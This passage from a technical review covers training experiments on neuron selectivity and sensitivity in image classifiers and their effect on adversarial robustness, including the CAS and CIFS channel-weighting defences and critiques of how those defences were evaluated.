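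None of these studies compared neurons with autoencoder units and randomly rotated directions in the same layer by undoing the attack's changes to each. A direct test would rank the members of each group by how much they contribute to the wrong answer, then restore the top few to their values on the clean image. If restoring a few neurons corrected the prediction as often as restoring the same number of autoencoder units, the neuron would be a reasonable unit for studying attacks.

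## Training experiments that alter neurons and test robustness

Training experiments give better evidence about whether the neurons that change most under attack make a network vulnerable. Comparing clean and attacked pictures cannot show this, because an attack changes many things in the network at once. In a training experiment, researchers train two groups of networks with the same design, pictures and schedule, but add a term to one group's loss that pushes its neurons towards some property. If the groups differ by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the added term caused the difference.

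A term added to the training loss can change more than the intended property. For example, a penalty on selective neurons might also shrink weights or silence neurons. Either change could affect accuracy, so these experiments need controls, as ablation experiments do.

### Making neurons less or more selective

Leavitt and Morcos used this approach to test whether networks need class selectivity. The selectivity index has a gradient, so they could put it straight into the loss:

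$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. $SI_{u,l}$ is the selectivity of neuron $u$ in layer $l$, $U_l$ is the number of neurons in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the wide late layers from dominating. A negative $\alpha$ makes neurons less selective, and a positive one more selective. The output layer is excluded because each of its neurons must represent one class.

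They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks for each value of $\alpha$ on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. With $\alpha$ at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was the same as without the term. Below about −3.5, accuracy fell below that level.

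On CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet-20 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a VGG-16, reducing selectivity by a factor of 5 lowered accuracy by half a point.

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest $\alpha$ tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet-18 classified only about 25% of pictures correctly. Silent neurons don't seem to explain the drop, although a neuron that is off for nearly every picture can score very high on the selectivity index. At $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already dropped, most neurons were still active on at least 80% of pictures.

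A network could also satisfy the penalty by rotating a layer, so that combinations of neurons carry the class information instead of single neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared layers with a measure that ignores rotation, and found that the penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. They also searched each layer for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum, averaged over the network, fell as the penalty grew.

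In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being next to the output layer protects them from the penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that single neurons near the output can be less selective without harm, but not that those layers don't need directions that favour one class. The penalty also doesn't target other kinds of role, so a neuron that responds to wheels could keep its role if several classes of picture contain wheels.

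### Corrupted pictures and attacked pictures

In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that the same penalty has opposite effects on the retrained networks' robustness to attacks and to ordinary image damage such as noise, blur or a change in brightness. A longer version, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), adds a larger network and more controls.

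Less selective networks were more robust to ordinary image damage. With $\alpha$ at −2, the ResNet-18's average accuracy over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved for every kind. Some of this gain comes from higher accuracy in general, but clean accuracy never rose above 53.6%, so accuracy on damaged images rose from about 26% of clean accuracy to at least 32%. When Leavitt and Morcos divided by clean accuracy for each kind of damage at the highest severity, 12 of the 15 still improved.

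The more selective a network was, the better it withstood adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos used PGD and the simpler FGSM, which takes one large step in the direction that raises the loss. When the changes to the picture were very small, differences in clean accuracy determined which networks did better, but as the changes grew, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy.

These attacks were not strong. The PGD attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, but it took steps of 0.0001. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it needs more than 600 steps to reach that limit. In the 40 steps that Leavitt and Morcos used to study how attacks spread through the layers, a colour value can change by at most about 1/255. FGSM makes larger changes, but its single step often misses the most damaging ones.

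A network can also look robust because its gradients give an attacker no useful directions, even though adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. To check for it, Leavitt and Morcos created adversarial examples using networks trained without the extra term and tested them on networks trained with it. The more selective networks again held up better when the attack was strong, so masking does not fully explain their robustness. Attacking each network directly without using gradients would have been a better check, because adversarial examples made for one network often work less well on a network trained differently.

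Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on differences between neurons. For each neuron, they measured how much a tiny change in the picture would alter its activation. In more selective networks, this sensitivity varied more between pictures and, in most layers, between neurons. They suggest that a network is harder to attack when few of its neurons have activations that are reliably easy to change. They also found that the class scores of more selective networks changed less when the picture changed slightly. This is weaker support than it seems, because dividing all of a network's scores by 10 makes them change a tenth as much without making the network any harder to fool.

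The link between selectivity and robustness also appears when training changes robustness. Networks trained on PGD examples became more selective, and stronger attacks during training increased the effect. This trend was clear only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded neurons that the training had left permanently silent. AugMix, which trains networks on blends of altered pictures, made neurons slightly less selective.

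### Stabilising the most sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues altered neurons' sensitivity instead of their selectivity. They first showed that adversarial training already reduces sensitivity. In two CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, adversarial training made activations change less under attack across whole layers, not only in the most sensitive neurons. A clear gap in sensitivity remained between the top 10% of neurons and the rest.

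Their method, sensitive neuron stabilising, aims at that top 10%. They attack an ordinarily trained network with PGD, pick the most sensitive neurons in the chosen layers, and then train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda \sum_{l \in S}\;\sum_{m \in \Omega_l} \frac{\|F_l^m(x) - F_l^m(x')\|_1}{\dim F_l^m(x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual loss for adversarial training, $S$ is the set of chosen layers and $\Omega_l$ is the set of sensitive neurons in layer $l$. The second term adds up how much those neurons change between a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took the last six convolutional layers as $S$, set $\lambda$ to 5 and kept the weights of the earlier layers fixed.

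A lower penalty does not guarantee a more robust network, because rescaling neurons can lower it, just as it can lower weight norm, without changing any prediction. The accuracy under attack is therefore the real test:

| Neurons stabilised | Clean pictures | PGD | C&W | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training alone) | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% | 44.5% |
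| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% | 43.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% | 43.3% |

C&W is the attack of Carlini and Wagner. NAttack is a black-box attack, which means that it uses only the network's outputs. (The 37.4% differs slightly from the 37.2% that Zhang and colleagues give for adversarial training elsewhere in the paper.)

Stabilising the most sensitive neurons gave 2.2 points higher accuracy under PGD than adversarial training alone, and 1.7 points higher than stabilising every neuron. The gain was similar under the other two attacks. For ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under PGD rose by 1.6 points, from 11.4% to 13.0%. Updating the list of sensitive neurons during training made almost no difference.

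Stabilising randomly chosen neurons gave mixed results. The network trained this way beat adversarial training alone on four of the six attacks but did 1.9 points worse under PGD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stabilising the wrong neurons does harm, and suggest that it adds meaningless gradients to the training. The drop under PGD may reflect variation between adversarial training runs more than harm from the choice of neurons. They repeated the random choice three times and give a range for it, but they give none for the other rows of the table.

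The comparison between sensitive neurons and all neurons has a flaw too. The penalty is a sum, so including every neuron adds ten times as many terms, and Zhang and colleagues mention only $\lambda = 5$ for CIFAR-10. If they used that value throughout, the network penalized on all neurons had a much larger penalty, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have closed the gap.

After training, sensitivity in the stabilised network had dropped sharply in the six layers that had the penalty but stayed high in the earlier layers, whose weights were fixed. The network still resisted attacks better than one in which adversarial training had lowered sensitivity throughout. This degree of robustness therefore does not seem to require low sensitivity in the early layers, which complicates the idea that adversarial training works by making every neuron less sensitive.

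All the PGD tests of stabilised networks in the paper stopped at ten steps, and a longer attack can change accuracy by as much as the method did. In a separate study, *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation size. Its accuracy was 46.6% after 20 steps and 44.7% after 100. A longer attack might lower the accuracy of the stabilised network and the networks it was compared with by the same number of points, which would leave the gain intact, but the ten-step results cannot show whether it would. PGD did more damage to the stabilised network than either of two black-box attacks, which is reassuring because black-box attacks would often do more damage than PGD if the network's gradients were masked.

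### Sensitivity from the neuron to the prediction

Zhang and colleagues measure how far an attack on the picture moves a neuron. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use the same word for something else, which is how far a neuron has to move before the prediction changes:

$$\Delta(i,x) = \text{the smallest change to the output of neuron } i \text{ that changes the predicted class of } x$$

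A small $\Delta$ means a sensitive neuron. No attack on the picture enters into the definition. For neurons in the layer just before the class scores, it has a simple solution. If the correct class $y$ leads a rival class $\hat{y}$ by a score of $s_y - s_{\hat{y}}$, then

$$\Delta(i,x) = \frac{s_y - s_{\hat{y}}}{W_{i,\hat{y}} - W_{i,y}}$$

where $W_{i,y}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to class $y$. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 points, and the neuron has a weight of 0.5 for the rival and −0.1 for the correct class. Each unit of extra activation then closes the gap by 0.6, so the neuron has to rise by 10. A neuron with outgoing weights close to zero can therefore be very sensitive by Zhang and colleagues' measure but hardly sensitive by this one.

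A neuron with a small $\Delta$ may still be hard for an attacker to exploit, because the formula does not account for how far a change to the picture can push it. Suri and Evans tested this with attacks that each targeted one neuron. They calculated what the class scores would be if that neuron alone changed by $\Delta$, then searched for an altered picture that produced those scores. In adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded less often as $\Delta$ grew, at least for the 400 or so most sensitive of the 512 neurons. The other neurons hardly varied across the picture collection.

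For an ordinary VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, an attack targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 34.1% of pictures within an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Targeting each of the 16 most sensitive neurons separately, and counting a picture as fooled if any attempt worked, raised this to 99.9%, as high as PGD's rate. The paper's title overstates this result, because the attack uses one neuron to choose the class scores to aim for, but the altered picture may reach those scores by changing hundreds of neurons.

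Simply removing the sensitive neurons did not help. Without the most sensitive 20%, the network lost 9 points of clean accuracy and 3 points of robustness, whereas it could lose almost half of the layer's neurons with little effect if those had a large $\Delta$. So Suri and Evans trained a network to depend less on any one neuron, by adding this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{k(C-1)}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\;\sum_{c\neq y}|W_{j,y}-W_{j,c}| \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\left|\frac{z_j\,(W_{j,y}-W_{j,\hat{y}})}{\sum_i z_i}\right|$$

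$C$ is the number of classes and $z_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. The first part penalises neurons whose weights strongly separate the correct class from the others, and the second penalises neurons that contribute a large share of the lead over the rival class. Each part applies only to its $k$ highest-scoring neurons. The method needs no adversarial images, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training.

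The results look excellent under PGD. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 pictures on which each attack succeeded, within the same limit of 8/255:

| Training of the VGG-19 | Clean accuracy | PGD succeeds | 16-neuron attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial ($L_\infty$) | 78.3% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| With the sensitivity penalty | 92.9% | 49.5% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans say that their network is more robust to $L_\infty$ attacks than the adversarially trained one, but this holds only for PGD. Their own 16-neuron attack fooled their network on 66.9% of images, while neither attack fooled the adversarially trained network on more than 50.7%. PGD, which ran for 100 steps from 20 starting points, did at least as well as the 16-neuron attack on the other two networks but worse on theirs. This suggests that the penalty made the gradients less useful to the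 attacker.

They also found that attacked pictures made on an ordinary network, without access to the defended one, fooled the defended network at a high rate. They call this peculiar and suspect that the two networks have similar boundaries between classes. The same result would be expected if the defended network still had most of its old weaknesses but they were hard to find with PGD.

The penalty does seem to help, since either attack fools an ordinary network almost every time but fools this one less often. But 66.9% is only the best result from two attacks, so the network could be more vulnerable than these tests show.

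### Weighting channels for each picture

Some defences change the network's structure by adding a component that raises or lowers neurons' activations as each picture passes through. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) began by comparing how clean and attacked pictures activate the layer before the class scores. In ordinary networks, attacked pictures produced higher activations overall and activated the channels more evenly, including many that clean pictures of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training lowered the activations, but attacked pictures still activated some of these rarely used channels.

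Their method, channel-wise activation suppressing or CAS, adds a small classifier to a layer inside the network. The classifier averages each channel over the picture and learns a weight $M_{k,c}$ from every channel $k$ to every class $c$. The network then multiplies each channel's activation map by its weight for one class:

$$\tilde{f}_k = f_k \cdot M_{k,y}$$

During training, $y$ is the correct class. At test time the correct class is unknown, so the network uses the class that the small classifier predicts. This is a weakness, because an attacker who gets the small classifier to predict "bird" for an image of a truck also makes the network turn up the bird channels and turn down the truck channels.

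Yan and colleagues tested CAS with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. Theirs could aim at the final prediction, at the predictions of the small classifiers, or at a mixture:

$$\ell_\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\ell(\text{final}) + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\text{average } \ell(\text{small classifiers})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for a prediction. They tried a range of values for $\beta$ and reported the one that did the most damage. These are the accuracies of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after 100 steps of PGD, including CIFS, Yan and colleagues' own defence:

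| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.2% | 49.9% |
| Mixture with $\beta = 2$ | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| Both small classifiers | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| First small classifier only | 43.2% | 52.8% |

The same network without either defence scored 44.7%. Under an attack on its final prediction, CAS scored higher than its 86.7% on clean pictures, which shows that the attack was not working. With $\beta = 2$, CAS seems to gain 6 points, but it loses 1.5 points when the attack targets the first small classifier. Bai and colleagues had reported that CAS consistently improved robustness, but according to Yan and colleagues, the attacks Bai's group used had the same $\beta$ as training.

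Like CAS, two earlier neuron-level defences failed against adaptive attacks. Bai and colleagues note the failure of k-Winner-Takes-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Yan and colleagues list stochastic activation pruning, which keeps activations at random but favours large ones, among the defences that failed.

### Selecting channels by their relevance

CIFS, short for channel-wise importance-based feature selection, also uses small classifiers, but it does not stake everything on their top answer. It calculates how strongly each channel supports the two classes with the highest scores, and turns the result into a multiplier:

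$$g_k = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_k}\,(p_1 + p_2), \qquad m_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest scores from the small classifier, $\delta_k$ is a small amount added everywhere in channel $k$, and $m_k$ is the factor that multiplies the channel. A channel that counts against both top-scoring classes gets a factor close to zero.

Using the two highest-scoring classes helps because an attack usually leaves the correct class among them. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the correct class scored highest on 46.6% of attacked pictures and was in the top two on 71.7%. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, fooling the small classifier was enough to fool the whole network. When they used two, attacks on a small classifier left it right on 48.7% of pictures, but the network's final answer was right on 55.0%.

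Yan and colleagues also tried different multipliers to find out which changes to the channels helped. Under 20 steps of PGD, the plain network scored 46.6%. A multiplier that nearly switched off the channels counting against the likely classes, and left the others alone, raised this to 49.9%. The multiplier above, which also favours the most relevant channels, reached 51.2%, so most of the gain came with suppressing the opposing channels. With the full multiplier, each class relied on a few channels, and most of the rest were nearly silent. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that more selective networks resist attacks better, although Yan and colleagues did not measure selectivity.

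Both methods scale each channel by a single factor. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) instead scales the individual values in each activation map.

### How much of the gain remains

Under the adaptive attack, CIFS scored 48.7% at worst, 4 points above plain adversarial training. Its advantage was about half as large in a harder test, for which Yan and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set that counts a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it. One was an automatically tuned version of PGD, and the other was Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. Plain adversarial training scored 44.0%, CAS 42.7% and CIFS 46.2%. The test used 2,000 pictures, so the 2.2-point advantage of CIFS over plain adversarial training amounts to 44 pictures.

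When training stops matters even more. An adversarially trained network often becomes less robust late in training, because it fits the attacked training pictures too closely. The comparisons so far used the networks as they stood at the end. Yan and colleagues also report each network at its most robust point, here under 100 steps of PGD:

| Network | Plain, at its best | Plain, at the end | CIFS, at its best | CIFS, at the end |
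|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| WRN-28-10 (a wider ResNet) | 54.2% | 47.1% | 52.0% | 51.5% |

At their best points in training, the two versions of ResNet-18 were practically equal, and the plain WRN-28-10 was 2 points better than the one with CIFS. The gain of 4 points therefore comes mainly from preventing the decline late in training, not from reaching a higher level of robustness than the plain network can. Yan and colleagues argue for comparing networks at the end of training, and preventing the decline is useful, but setting aside some pictures to decide when to stop can avoid most of it without CIFS.

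The benefit of CIFS also depends on the kind of adversarial training. CIFS raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points with a variant that trains on gradually stronger attacks. With TRADES, a popular variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness, CIFS lowered accuracy under attack from 48.8% to 43.7%.

Plain adversarial training gained more from two changes that don't involve choosing neurons. Stopping the ResNet-18's training at its best point added 4.8 points, and replacing it with the wider network added another 4.7.
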